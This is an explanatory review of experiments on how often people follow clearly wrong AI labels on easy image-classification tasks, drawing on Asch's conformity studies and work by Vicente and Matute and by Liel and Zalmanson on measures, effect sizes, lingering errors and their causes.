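# How often people follow clearly wrong algorithmic recommendations on simple image-classification tasks

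## What counts as following clearly wrong advice, and how is it measured?

A psychology student looks at a square on a screen that represents a patient's tissue sample. The square is made up of 2,500 small cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. The student has learned that the patient has a disease (the fictitious Lindsay Syndrome) if there are more dark cells than light ones, and is healthy if there are more light cells. The student must answer "positive" or "negative". In this square 60% of the cells are light, so the correct answer is "negative", but an orange label above the square reads "POSITIVE +", which the student takes to be the recommendation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

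In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had 85 students classify 60 labeled squares, with ten wrong labels scattered among 50 correct ones. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, without an AI, and chose which would be wrong. Another 84 students classified the same squares without labels and averaged 0.69 errors on the ten that were mislabeled for the first group.

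Experiments like this one are relevant wherever people are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes. For example, paid online workers correct machine-made labels for photographs, and the European Union's AI Act mandates human supervision of AI in high-impact areas (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*). These checks are useful only if people reject wrong output, and an easy picture with a wrong label is about the easiest possible test of that ability.

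Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied how pilots, and students in simulated flight tasks, used automated aids. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system failed to flag it. The student who answers "positive" to the mostly light square commits a commission error. If the software marked only suspicious samples and failed to mark a diseased one, a student who let that sample through would make an omission error. A student who accepts a wrong "NEGATIVE" label on a diseased sample still makes a commission error, because the student acted on advice. Experiments that put a label on every image therefore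 measure almost only commission errors.

### Asch's line-judgement experiments

The basic design is much older than algorithmic advice. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the psychologist Solomon Asch examined what people do when everyone around them denies something they can plainly see. He seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and showed them two cards. One card had a single vertical line, and the other had three lines of different lengths, one of them the same length as the line on the first card. Each student in turn called out the number of the matching line. The group did this 18 times.

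All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, which differed in length from the right one by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat in the next-to-last seat and so heard almost the whole group before answering. On the other six, including the first two, the group answered correctly, which Asch hoped would make the majority seem trustworthy.

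Asch's 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials, in which the majority answered incorrectly. A comparison group of 37 students, who judged the same lines in writing without knowing anyone else's answers, erred on 0.7%. The lines were easy to judge, so the majority's influence accounts for practically all of the errors.

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, took their set-up from this tradition, replacing Asch's roomful of students with an AI recommendation. They use "algorithmic conformity" to mean adopting an algorithm's answer against one's own better judgement. The analogy fits the task better than the situation. Asch's students had to disagree aloud in front of their peers, whereas an online worker disagrees with a label by clicking a button. The label is also only one source. When Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, varied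 the number of opponents, students erred on only 3.6% of critical trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. Giving the student one truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their usual number. The famous "about a third" therefore applies to a unanimous group of at least three, and is not the rate to expect for a single recommendation from any source.

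### Following rate, baseline and excess error

A wrong-advice trial is one on which the recommendation is incorrect. The following rate, F, is the share of these trials on which the person's final answer matches the recommendation. F alone overstates the effect of the advice, because some people would have got the image wrong anyway. To account for this, the unaided baseline, U, measures the error rate on the same images among people who see no recommendation.

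For a task with two possible answers, two further measures follow:

- excess error = F − U
- share of otherwise correct answers overturned = (F − U) / (1 − U)

In an invented case with F = 20% and U = 5%, people working alone would answer 50 of 1,000 wrong-advice trials wrongly and 950 correctly. When they see the wrong label, they answer 200 wrongly. The excess error is 15 percentage points, or 150 trials. Those 150 must come from the 950 trials they would otherwise have answered correctly, so they make up about 16% of that group (150 / 950).

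That last step assumes that wrong advice corrects nobody, so all 50 of the trials that would have gone wrong without the label also go wrong with it. This is plausible when there are two answers, since someone who misreads the picture sees a label that agrees with them and has no reason to look again. But a label might prompt a careless person to look properly, and some people may distrust the system enough to answer against it. If wrong labels did correct some of the 50, they must have turned more than 150 correct answers into wrong ones to reach the total of 200, so the formula gives a lower bound. The upper bound assumes that all 50 were corrected, which makes the share 200 / 950, or 21%. The two bounds are close together when U is small, which is one practical reason to run such experiments on easy images.

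A harder image shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 40% of people misread it on their own and 50% give the wrong answer when it comes with a wrong label. The excess error is 10 points, smaller than in the easy case, and the share of correct answers overturned is 17%, almost the same as in the easy case. A headline of "half of participants' answers followed the faulty AI" would still be accurate.

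### Percentages of tasks and percentages of people

Published figures come in two units that are easy to confuse. Liel and Zalmanson gave their main range as a percentage of tasks in *TURNING OFF YOUR BETTER JUDGEMENT* (2023), but used percentages of participants in the abstract of their 2025 article. The same F, the share of wrong labels followed, can correspond to very different percentages of participants. For example, if each person sees ten wrong labels and has an independent 20% chance of following each one, F is 20% and 89% of people will follow at least once. If a fifth of the people follow every time and the rest never do, F is still 20%, but only 20% of people follow at least once.

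Asch's results fall between these extremes, with conformity concentrated in some students. If every student had had the same 36.8% chance of erring on each of the 12 critical trials, only about one in 250 would have finished without an error. In fact, 29 of the 123 students made no errors, six erred on all 12 trials, and the rest were spread widely in between.

These results can be summarized accurately in two ways that seem to conflict. About three quarters of the students erred at least once with the majority present, and about 95% gave the correct answer against it at least once. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a review of textbooks in which 16 books mentioned the first figure and none mentioned the second. Both figures depend heavily on how many chances each person had, and a study with 12 wrong-advice trials will nearly always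 produce a larger "at least once" figure than a study with one.

### When an error is not a case of following

With two answer options, every error on a wrong-advice trial matches the recommendation. With three or more, a person can also choose a wrong answer that wasn't recommended. For example, someone who sees a photograph of a dog with the recommendation "cat" and answers "wolf" has made an error without following the advice.

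Asch's figure of 36.8% is strictly an error rate, so F in his experiment may have been somewhat lower. His 1955 article presents the figure as acceptance of the majority's wrong judgements, but his fuller 1956 monograph shows that he counted every error on a critical trial, including those that went in the majority's direction without matching its answer. On one comparison, the line to be matched was 3 inches long and the majority picked a 4¼-inch line, but the card also had a 3¾-inch line. If a student named the 3¾-inch line, Asch counted that error too.

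Two recent conformity studies handle this point more carefully, though they apply Asch's design to language models rather than people. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) takes how often a model picks the group's answer and subtracts how often it picks that answer when alone. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) counts only the cases in which a model drops the answer it gave alone for the specific wrong answer the group endorsed. For experiments on people with several answer options, either measure would be better than an error rate alone. Where a study reports only errors, the excess error is the error rate on wrong-advice trials minus U, and some of that excess may not come from following the advice.

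### Advice with the image, or after a first answer

Experimenters commonly present advice in one of two ways. Vicente and Matute showed the label and the tissue sample at the same time. In the other design, participants first answer alone, then see the recommendation and may revise their answer.

When participants answer before seeing the advice, the researcher can directly measure the share of correct answers that wrong advice overturned, without assuming who would have erred alone. But this order also changes the behaviour under study, because participants have to engage with the picture before any advice reaches them and then have an answer of their own to defend. When the label and image appear together, a participant can copy the label and barely glance at the picture. A hurried worker can do the same in a pre-annotation workflow, where a machine proposes labels and people accept or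 correct them. Following rates from the two orders therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the images and labels are identical.

Asch's procedure was closer to the simultaneous order. The cards stayed in view while the others called out their answers, and nobody recorded a private first judgement from the student being tested, so Asch needed the separate group of 37.

### Planted errors, and what makes them clear

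In nearly all of this work, researchers plant the wrong advice. A real classifier often makes its mistakes on blurred or ambiguous images, where a person who follows it may be making a reasonable guess. Planting the advice lets researchers put a wrong label on an image that people can easily identify, and show the same wrong label to everyone.

Planting errors also means that researchers decide how trustworthy the source looks. Vicente and Matute kept wrong labels out of the first ten trials so that students had time to develop some trust, and made the label right on 50 of 60 squares. Asch's majority was wrong on two thirds of its answers. A following rate from planted errors measures how people respond to that kind of wrong label at that error rate, but not how often such labels occur in real work.

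Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants. Some of the students in Asch's experiments told him afterwards that they had gone along with the group to avoid spoiling his results. A participant's answer may therefore differ from what they saw.

A workable criterion for "clearly wrong" advice is that comparable people label the same images almost perfectly without help. A researcher's own impression that an error is obvious is not enough. Liel and Zalmanson (2020), in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, describe the algorithmic mistakes in their tasks as "relatively visible", which is a fair description but not a measurement. The images need to be the same because a low average error over a whole set can hide a few difficult pictures. If the wrong labels are on those pictures, the average is weak evidence of whether people could have known better.

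By this standard, Asch's task, with an error rate of 0.7%, is about as clear as a task can be. The tissue samples are less clear, with an average of 0.69 errors in ten, or about 7%. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the mostly light squares with wrong labels were harder than the others, though still easy to tell apart. The average probably overstates the difficulty for most students, because the standard deviation was 1.83, well over twice the mean, which suggests that a handful of students made most of the errors. There is no natural cut-off between clear and unclear, so the baseline error rate should always be reported alongside the rate at which people follow wrong advice.

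The share of people who follow wrong advice can vary widely even on tasks where people almost never err on their own. Asch's comparison group was almost perfect on every critical trial, but error rates among students who faced the majority ranged from 17.1% to 54.5% across those trials. He also widened the difference between the lines, hoping to find an error so obvious that every student would reject it, but some still gave in when the difference was seven inches.

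## How often do gig workers accept image labels they could see are wrong?

In three experiments with 1,085 workers, Liel and Zalmanson found that people followed clearly wrong algorithmic recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Both figures fall between the error rates Asch found when one person contradicted a student and when a whole group did.

These figures come from a 2023 conference paper, one of several overlapping publications from a research programme at Tel Aviv University. Liel worked on the programme as a doctoral student from 2020 to 2025, with Zalmanson as one of two advisers. For the first publication, a short conference paper in 2020, Liel and Zalmanson recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to make simple perceptual judgements. The workers received misleading advice that they believed an AI had calculated. Liel and Zalmanson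 described the advice as having "strong persuasive power", but called the results initial and gave no rates in their abstract.

Liel and Zalmanson report the fullest version in their 2025 journal article, which covers four studies of simple image classification with 1,445 crowdworkers. It shares its main title with the 2023 paper and probably includes many of the same participants, so the two totals shouldn't be added together.

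The abstracts of these papers give the main findings but don't describe the images, the answer options, the workers' pay or the mix of correct and wrong recommendations. They also don't report a control group's accuracy or how often workers followed recommendations in each condition. Some of these gaps affect what readers can conclude from the headline range.

### How much of the range comes from the advice

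The control group's accuracy matters most when the following rate is low. In the 2025 abstract, Liel and Zalmanson write that participants could do the tasks "perfectly without support". If that means participants made no errors unaided, the wrong recommendations account for the whole following rate and changed between 8.8% and 26.5% of answers from correct to incorrect.

But hurried online workers may not have labelled the images perfectly without advice, and even Asch's comparison group made a few mistakes. Suppose the task had two answer options and an unaided error rate of 7%, about the same as for Vicente and Matute's tissue samples. Wrong advice would then have added less than 2 percentage points of error at the bottom of the range and almost 20 at the top. With more than two options, the correction would be smaller, because a worker who misreads a picture won't necessarily pick the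 recommended answer. The high figure is therefore good evidence that wrong advice changes answers on easy images, but whether the low figure is too depends on how accurate the workers were without advice.

The abstract also doesn't identify the conditions that produced the lowest rate, 8.8%, and the highest, 26.5%. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact, but this may not explain the roughly threefold difference. The range covers three studies, and differences in their tasks, participants or presentation of the advice could have produced the same spread.

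### A second range, in a different unit

AIMLAB, Zalmanson's research group, reported in a February 2026 news item about the four experiments that 19% to 26.5% of participants conformed to clearly wrong AI recommendations. The upper figure is the same as in 2023, but the lower one is more than twice as high, and the percentages are now of people instead of tasks.

The two units give the same number only if each worker saw a single wrong recommendation, or if every worker who followed one wrong recommendation followed all of them. Both figures may be 26.5% for one of these reasons, or the news item may have used "participants" imprecisely.

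The change from 8.8% to 19% is harder to interpret. It could come from the change of unit alone. The news item could also have left out a condition with a low rate, or the 2025 article could have analyzed a different set of experiments. Merging the ranges into "9% to 27% of people" would produce a figure that neither source reports.

If the highest figure, 26.5%, is the share of wrong recommendations followed, workers in that condition gave a different answer on the other 73.5%. A substantial minority of answers followed obviously wrong advice, but this doesn't show that the typical worker had stopped looking at the pictures.

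### The same wrong advice from people

Some of this acceptance could have little to do with AI, since a worker who wants to finish quickly may accept any label, whatever its source. Liel and Zalmanson's (2023) comparison with human advice helps to separate this habit from a response to AI in particular. Workers were more likely to conform to algorithmic recommendations than to identical ones generated by humans.

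Using identical recommendations keeps the difficulty of the pictures constant. Suppose 10% of workers accept whatever label they see. If the experimenters assign workers to the two sources at random, these workers should add about 10 points to the rate at which each group follows recommendations, and subtracting one rate from the other largely removes their effect. The remaining difference reflects what workers think or feel about the source.

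The abstract doesn't give the size of that difference, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. If workers followed the AI on 25% of tasks and people on 23%, they would mostly be responding to advice in general. If they followed people on only 5%, most of the effect would be specific to AI.

The 2020 paper instead compared AI advice with advice presented as "crowd-based", and the AI advice was again more persuasive. Workers may know how carelessly some online tasks get done and discount a crowd's advice for that reason, even though it suggests that many people looked at the image and agreed.

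In the talk *When Algorithms Lead & Humans Follow*, which covered 1,449 participants in the same line of research, Zalmanson (2024) also reported that people conformed more to AI advice than to identical human advice. Conformity persisted in a further task, judging the sentiment shown on faces, which the researchers chose because people consider it less well suited to AI.

That result makes it harder to attribute all of the workers' acceptance of wrong labels to a belief that computers are good at recognizing images. The faces also need their own unaided baseline before a wrong label on them counts as obviously wrong, because whether a face looks pleased or annoyed can be a matter of opinion, while the identity of a common object usually isn't.

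### What lowered the rate

Liel and Zalmanson set out in the 2020 paper to explore ways of reducing conformity, but the abstract doesn't identify the methods or report whether any worked. The one clear result on this point in the later work is that workers conformed less when they perceived the real-life impact of their decisions as high. The 2023 paper, the 2024 talk and the 2025 article all include this result, but they probably share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as three replications.

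The result suggests that some workers who follow a wrong label could have rejected it if they had more reason to care, which fits the claim that they can see the right answer. But it doesn't show how caring more changes what they do. A worker who believes the labels matter may look at the picture for longer, or may look just as briefly but feel more justified in contradicting the AI.

The causal interpretation also depends on why workers differed in how much impact they thought their answers had. If the researchers randomly told some workers that their answers had serious consequences, the comparison supports a causal effect. If they instead asked workers how important the task seemed, conscientious workers might have both rated it as more important and checked the pictures more carefully. The wording of the abstracts fits either design.

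The finding is still a warning for routine labeling. Someone sorting hundreds of photographs for a few cents each may not know what the labels are for, even if a company later uses them to train a system with serious consequences. The job can therefore feel unimportant to them, even though it depends on their care.

### Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI

In the 2025 article, Liel and Zalmanson proposed that workers follow wrong advice partly because of normative pressure, which they attribute to the legitimacy that algorithms have in social or work settings. They added this to two earlier explanations, confidence in the AI's superior judgement and a wish to save attention. They measured the pressure by workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI and found that it partially mediated the overreliance.

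A mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that appears to run through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Suppose workers follow a wrong label 25% of the time when it comes from an AI and 15% of the time when it comes from a person, so the total effect of the source is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that workers in the AI group rate their discomfort at disagreeing one point higher on average, on a seven-point scale, and that among workers who received advice from the same source, each extra point of discomfort goes with a following rate 4 percentage points higher.

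The indirect effect, through discomfort, is then 1 × 4 = 4 points. The other 6 points are the direct effect, which is everything discomfort doesn't account for. Discomfort would then partially mediate the effect, accounting for 40% of the total. These numbers are invented. The 2025 abstract doesn't report the mediated share or the comparison used to calculate it, so "partially" could mean most of the effect or a small fraction of it.

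If workers are randomly assigned advice from either an AI or a person, the experiment can show that the source changes both their discomfort and how often they follow the advice. It can't show in the same way that discomfort causes following, because discomfort wasn't randomly assigned. People who doubt their eyesight or dislike conflict may feel more uncomfortable and also follow more often. If such traits produced the entire link between discomfort and following in the example, the calculation would still give an indirect effect of 4 points, although the true effect would be zero.

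The timing of the discomfort rating can cause a similar problem. If workers rate their discomfort after answering, someone who has just accepted an absurd label may report discomfort to make sense of what they did. The answer would then have influenced the rating instead of the other way round.

It is also unclear how well discomfort separates normative pressure from trust in the AI's ability. A worker who thinks the AI is almost always right may feel uneasy about contradicting it because they expect to be wrong, in which case the discomfort would result from informational influence. An analysis can adjust for measured beliefs about competence, but the adjustment will be inaccurate if those beliefs are measured poorly.

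The mediation result still gives the normative explanation some support, since that explanation would have looked much weaker if discomfort had been unrelated to following. But the result doesn't establish that reducing discomfort would reduce errors. A more direct experiment would change workers' discomfort, for example by assuring a random subset that disagreement is normal and welcome, and then count how many wrong labels they follow.

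### Competence, authority and the power to withhold pay

One part of the research programme is closer to a direct experiment, but it tested a different variable: how explicit the AI's formal authority was. In his 2024 talk, Zalmanson distinguished formal authority from "authority of competence", the perception that algorithms have superior capabilities. ERIM's *Under the Influence*, a talk abstract that also reports 1,449 participants, defines formal authority as the AI's perceived capacity to reward or penalize people based on whether they follow its advice. Conformity increased when the researchers made that authority more explicit.

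This is stronger evidence than a correlation with workers' feelings, because the experimenters changed the situation and how often workers followed the labels changed with it. But it also makes it less clear that these workers gave up their own judgement. On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can reject work and refuse to pay for it. A worker who believes that an AI helps to make that decision may know a label is wrong and accept it to protect their earnings. The researchers would count that answer as conformity, even though seeing the picture more clearly wouldn't change it.

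Zalmanson's 2024 talk also explained the main experiment with a different emphasis from the 2025 article. In the talk, Zalmanson said workers followed the algorithm mainly because they saw algorithms as more capable, and that formal authority strengthened this effect. Formal authority replaced competence as the explanation only in the facial-sentiment task. The 2025 abstract instead emphasises normative pressure and attributes the explanation based on confidence in the AI's judgement to prior research.

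The two accounts can both be true, since partial mediation leaves room for other causes and the same worker can trust an AI and feel awkward about contradicting it. But the behaviour is better established than any single reason for it, because the finding that workers follow obviously wrong advice stayed the same across two presentations of what seem to be largely the same experiments, while the explanation changed.

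Workplace pressure can also make people rely less on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a field experiment with 450 remote workers on an image-categorization job, workers adopted AI recommendations less often and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them.

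## How many more errors do people make than when they work unaided?

Liel and Zalmanson's abstracts don't give an unaided baseline, but in three experiments that Vicente and Matute ran in 2023, some people classified the images without labels. They got 6% or 7% of the key images wrong, while people who saw the same images with wrong labels got between 19% and 37% wrong.

### The task and the faulty AI

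Dark cells made up 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% or 80% of each tissue sample, and the rest were light. About half the participants learned that a mostly dark sample was positive for the disease, and the others learned the reverse, so a general preference for answering "positive" can't explain the results.

Everyone first practiced on six sample images in order of difficulty, then on the same six in random order. Anyone who got fewer than five right in the second round had to repeat the practice. The researchers excluded people who failed again, as well as anyone who misclassified more than half of the images in the first phase of the main task. These rules removed only two of 171 students in Experiment 1, one of 200 people in Experiment 2 and three of 200 in Experiment 3. They wouldn't have removed anyone merely for trusting the AI, since a person who copied every label in Experiment 1 would have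 got 50 of the 60 images right.

The simulated AI in the first two experiments labelled ten images of each mix. It got all ten 40/60 samples wrong and the rest right. Someone who had learned that mostly light samples were healthy would see the AI call every 40/60 sample diseased but correctly call the 30/70 and 20/80 samples healthy. In Experiment 3, people saw only 40 labelled images, ten of them 40/60 samples, so a quarter of the labels were wrong instead of a sixth.

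The students in Experiment 1 did the task in a laboratory. For the other two experiments, Vicente and Matute recruited people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and registered their plans in advance.

### Error rates with and without labels

The table gives the error rates on the 40/60 images during the first phase of each experiment. Because there are only two possible answers, the error rate with wrong labels is also the rate at which people followed those labels. The last two columns show excess error and overturned answers, calculated from Vicente and Matute's rates using the formulas for each.

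| Experiment | People with labels / without | Errors with wrong labels | Errors unaided | Excess error | Correct answers overturned (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 85 / 84 | 19% | 6% | 13 points | 14% |
| 2 (Prolific) | 100 / 99 | 35% | 6% | 29 points | 31% |
| 3 (Prolific) | 98 / 99 | 37% | 7% | 30 points | 32% |

The figures for Experiment 1 don't quite match those in Vicente and Matute's text, which gives averages of 2.21 errors out of ten with labels and 0.69 without, or 22% and 7%. The excess error is then 15 percentage points. The standard deviations in their table are also smaller than those in the text, by a similar proportion, so the mismatch may be a scaling error. By either set of figures, students made about three times as many errors with the wrong labels as without them. In the Prolific experiments, participants made five or six times as many.

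In the first phase of each experiment, neither group got more than 4% of the images in any other mix wrong. The group without labels did as well as the group with labels on most of these images, which confirms that the task was easy. The low error rate in the group with labels is little evidence of this, since someone who copied every label without looking would also have got these images right.

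The lower rate in Experiment 1 is weak evidence that students in a laboratory take more care than paid workers at home, because nobody assigned people at random to be students or online workers, and later student groups look more like the Prolific ones. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task to 86 medical students, who might have been expected to take a diagnosis more seriously. Those with labels got 35% of the 40/60 images wrong, against 1% for those without, so the difficulty of the images explains hardly any of these errors.

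Mostly light images might still be a special case, for instance if dark cells stand out and make a sample look darker than it is. Vicente and Matute (2026) checked this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* by moving the wrong labels to the 60/40 images. In one of these experiments, Prolific workers who had received no warning misclassified 35% of those images, compared with 4% for people without labels. The workers received £1.30 for a task that took about 13 minutes.

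### A minority who nearly always follow

Vicente and Matute report average error rates but not how many people made the errors. A calculation from their standard deviations suggests that a minority of people followed most of the wrong labels, while the rest followed few.

In the labelled group of Experiment 2, people's error rates on the ten wrongly labelled images varied much more than they would have if everyone had been equally likely to err. Vicente and Matute observed a standard deviation of 0.39. If everyone had had the same 35% chance of an error on each image, the standard deviation would have been √(0.35 × 0.65 / 10), or about 0.15. Around 80% of people would have made between two and five errors, and only about one in 75 would have made none. If 35% of people had erred every time and the rest never had, the standard deviation would have been about 0.48, the maximum possible with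 an average error rate of 35%.

One mixture that fits both the average and the spread has 37% of people answering wrongly on 85% of the wrongly labelled images, and the other 63% erring on 6% of them, the same rate as people without labels. Other mixtures would also fit, including ones with some people in the middle who checked the pictures at first and later stopped. But in any mixture that fits, many people have very low or very high error rates, and few have rates near 35%. Vicente and Matute have posted the individual data online, and counting how many people made zero, one, two or more errors would show the actual pattern.

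The other two experiments had a similar spread. In Experiment 1, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the observed value was 0.32 according to the text and 0.28 according to the table. In Experiment 3, the corresponding figures were 0.15 and 0.37. Asch's students also varied much more than chance would explain, so this unevenness isn't limited to advice from a machine.

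Because people varied so much, the averages are less certain than they would be if every answer were independent. Experiment 2 produced 1,000 answers to wrongly labelled images, but ten answers from someone who copies every label carry little more information than one. If each person is treated as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from about 27% to 43%. The 2025 analysis of the medical students appears to treat every answer as a separate observation. That hardly matters for a gap as wide as 35% against 1%, but it matters for the paper's claim that correct labels slightly improved students' later work. That claim rests on an error rate of about 0% on the other images, against 2% in the control group, and a few careless students in the control group could have produced the difference.

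People's opinions of the AI are the best clue to who followed it. In Experiment 1, people who made more errors on the 40/60 images also tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.54) and more accurate (0.56), and to have more confidence in AI in healthcare generally (0.47). The correlations in Experiment 2 were slightly higher, and among the medical students the correlation with helpfulness reached 0.74.

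Vicente and Matute take these correlations as a sign that trust leads people to follow the labels. But they asked the questions after the task, so following the labels could also have led people to trust them. In Experiment 3, all three correlations were below 0.1, and Vicente and Matute conclude that trust mattered less there, but they don't establish why. Each person in that experiment worked both with and without the labels, and so had a better opportunity to judge how useful the labels were.

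### More following as the session went on

In Experiments 2 and 3, Vicente and Matute compared errors on the first five wrongly labelled images with errors on the next five. Errors rose in both experiments, even though the later images were no harder. People didn't become warier as they saw more wrong labels.

Vicente and Matute suggest fatigue, habit or growing trust as possible reasons for the rise. Fatigue doesn't seem to have made the images harder to classify, since the unaided group in Experiment 2 got 6% of the 40/60 images wrong in the first 60 trials and 5% in the next 25. But it could still have made people with labels more willing to rely on them. In the 2026 series, Vicente and Matute saw the rise again in two experiments but found no clear change across trials in a third.

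If people follow wrong recommendations more often as they see more recommendations, a short experiment may understate how often this happens in a long labelling job. An online worker may see hundreds of recommended labels in a day, most of them correct, and have many more chances to stop checking them.

Many participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so unawareness doesn't seem to fully explain their errors. In Experiment 2, 58% of the labelled group said afterwards that they had detected errors in its advice, as did 80.7% of participants in Experiment 3. In the 2026 experiment with the 35% error rate, about 81% of the unwarned group noticed errors. On average, the people who noticed errors estimated that 19% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%.

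Participants were asked at the end whether they had seen errors and had only to answer yes or no, so someone who caught one wrong label and missed nine could truthfully answer yes. The question may also have prompted some people to report errors they hadn't seen. Still, knowing that the AI could make mistakes clearly didn't lead everyone to check the images. The 42% in Experiment 2 who reported no errors had seen ten wrong labels on pictures that people without labels almost always classified correctly.

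### Errors after the AI was switched off

After the 60 labelled images in Experiment 2, everyone classified 25 new samples without the AI. People who had seen labels got 18% of the new 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never seen them. The earlier labels had led people to make the same errors on new, unlabelled images.

In Experiment 3, one group classified 40 images with AI labels and then 40 without, and the other group did the reverse. On-screen messages told people whether the AI was on or off. The group that began with labels got 37% of the 40/60 images wrong with the AI on and 33% wrong with it off. The fairest comparison for the 33% is the other group's 7% error rate in its first phase, before it had seen any labels.

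Vicente and Matute report no significant drop in errors in this group after the AI was switched off, but this does not show that errors stayed the same. The test compared the last five labelled 40/60 images with the first five unlabelled ones and gave a t value of 2.86, which would ordinarily be clear evidence of a change. The result was not significant (p = 0.085) only because it was corrected for making many comparisons at once. Errors probably did fall somewhat, as they did in Experiment 2, while remaining far above the baseline.

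Other groups also kept making more errors after the AI's advice stopped. The medical students then got 26% of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 1% in the control group. In the 2026 experiment, the error rates were 24% for people who had seen advice without a warning and 6% for those who had worked alone throughout.

People made these later errors with no label on the screen, so they can't have been copying a label or reluctant to contradict one. Vicente and Matute suggest that people who had relied on the AI may have needed time to go back to looking carefully, or may have learned a new rule from its labels, such as "samples with this much dark in them are positive". They think learning better explains Experiment 3, because a slow return to careful work should have made errors decline over the unaided phase.

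Answers on ambiguous images support that view. The unaided phases of Experiments 2 and 3 included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. In Experiment 2, people who had seen the faulty labels put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 2.15 for people who had seen no labels. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. The gap was larger among the medical students, where 76% of such answers matched the AI's earlier error in the group that had seen its labels and 39% in the group that had not.

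The new rule may also have spread in the opposite direction, to samples that were more clearly light. In Experiment 3, people who had begun with labels got 5% of the 30/70 samples wrong once the AI was off, although the AI had labelled those samples correctly. The other group had made almost no errors on them when working alone. The evidence is weak because each person saw only five such images, but the result is what one would expect if people had moved the point at which they start calling a sample dark.

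*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar drift with a different task and a real machine-learning model. People saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They answered first, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "more sad", and could change their own. Before they encountered the AI, they called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". While they worked with it, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block. The AI's advice wasn't clearly wrong, because judging 12 faces in half a second is difficult, but the result shows that the drift doesn't depend on tissue samples or on seeing the label and the picture together.

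The errors persisted after the labels were removed, which complicates the idea that people were going against what they could see. Someone who had only copied labels without looking at the pictures would have had no reason to misclassify the 40/60 samples in particular afterwards. At least some of the followers must have looked at the samples and come to associate that mix with the wrong answer, and by the end they may have sincerely believed their answers were right. This could happen because they had learned the category "positive for Lindsay Syndrome" only minutes earlier. Ten wrong labels would be much less likely to change anyone's idea of what a cat looks like.

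### Working alone first

Vicente and Matute expected that people would resist the wrong labels better if they first did the task by themselves, and they designed Experiment 3 to test this. The 99 people who began without labels got only 7% of the 40/60 images wrong in that phase, so nearly all of them could do the task unaided.

After 40 images of independent practice, participants' error rate rose by 30 points to 37% when the AI was switched on and showed wrong labels. The group that had seen labels from the start had the same error rate, so the practice gave no measurable protection. The practice images also provide a second baseline, because they allow a comparison within the same people, while the table compares different people.

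Practice might work better if people were told how well they had done. In the medical students' version of the task, participants received no feedback on their answers after the initial training. If the 2023 participants received none either, they weren't told that they had classified ten 40/60 samples almost perfectly. They would then have had little reason to be confident that the AI was wrong when a label later contradicted them.

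### Limits of the tissue-sample experiments

In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called the design of the 2023 experiments "almost flawless" from a psychological point of view. But he cautioned that the experiments have very limited implications for physicians and their AI tools, because no trained clinicians took part and the researchers tested no approved software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute agreed and said the premise didn't match medical imaging.

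That criticism matters less for routine image labelling, where the pictures are often simple and the workers usually have no special training, so the Prolific participants are a reasonable stand-in for them. But the fictitious disease is still a problem, because it removes the knowledge and the consequences that people might have in a real job. Participants knew only what the experimenters had told them about Lindsay Syndrome, including that the AI was a system for helping doctors. Some may have assumed that it could detect signs of disease that their own simple colour rule missed. Workers who label familiar animals already know what a dog looks like, so they have much less reason to accept the label "cat" for one.

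The wrong labels were also systematic, with the AI making the same error on every 40/60 sample. This is a realistic fault, because a real classifier can consistently misclassify one kind of image, but it isn't the only kind. People could learn the error as a rule, and its consistency may have made it look deliberate. Wrong labels scattered at random over all six mixes would offer no such rule. They might lead to fewer errors during the labelled phase and would probably have little effect afterwards.

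In their 2023 experiments, Vicente and Matute put wrong labels only on the hardest samples that still had a right answer. The results therefore can't show whether people who accepted a wrong label on a sample that was 60% light would also have accepted one on a sample that was 80% light.

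## What happens when the image is harder to judge?

Accepting a wrong label on an easy picture is an avoidable mistake. On hard pictures, accepting labels can be the best policy, because someone who often misreads such pictures may do better trusting a good aid than their own eyes. A following rate that would be a failure on easy images can therefore be sensible on hard ones.

### When following is reasonable

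Suppose each picture has two possible labels, equally likely to be correct, and a person and a machine aid make errors independently. The person is right 95% of the time and the aid 80%. Out of 1,000 pictures, the person alone will be right on 190 (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.20) and the aid alone on 40 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80). When the two disagree, the person is right 83% of the time (190 / 230), so the person should overrule the aid.

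If the person is right on only 70% of the pictures, there are 140 pictures where only the person is right and 240 where only the aid is right. The aid is then right in 63% of the disagreements, so the person should follow it when they disagree.

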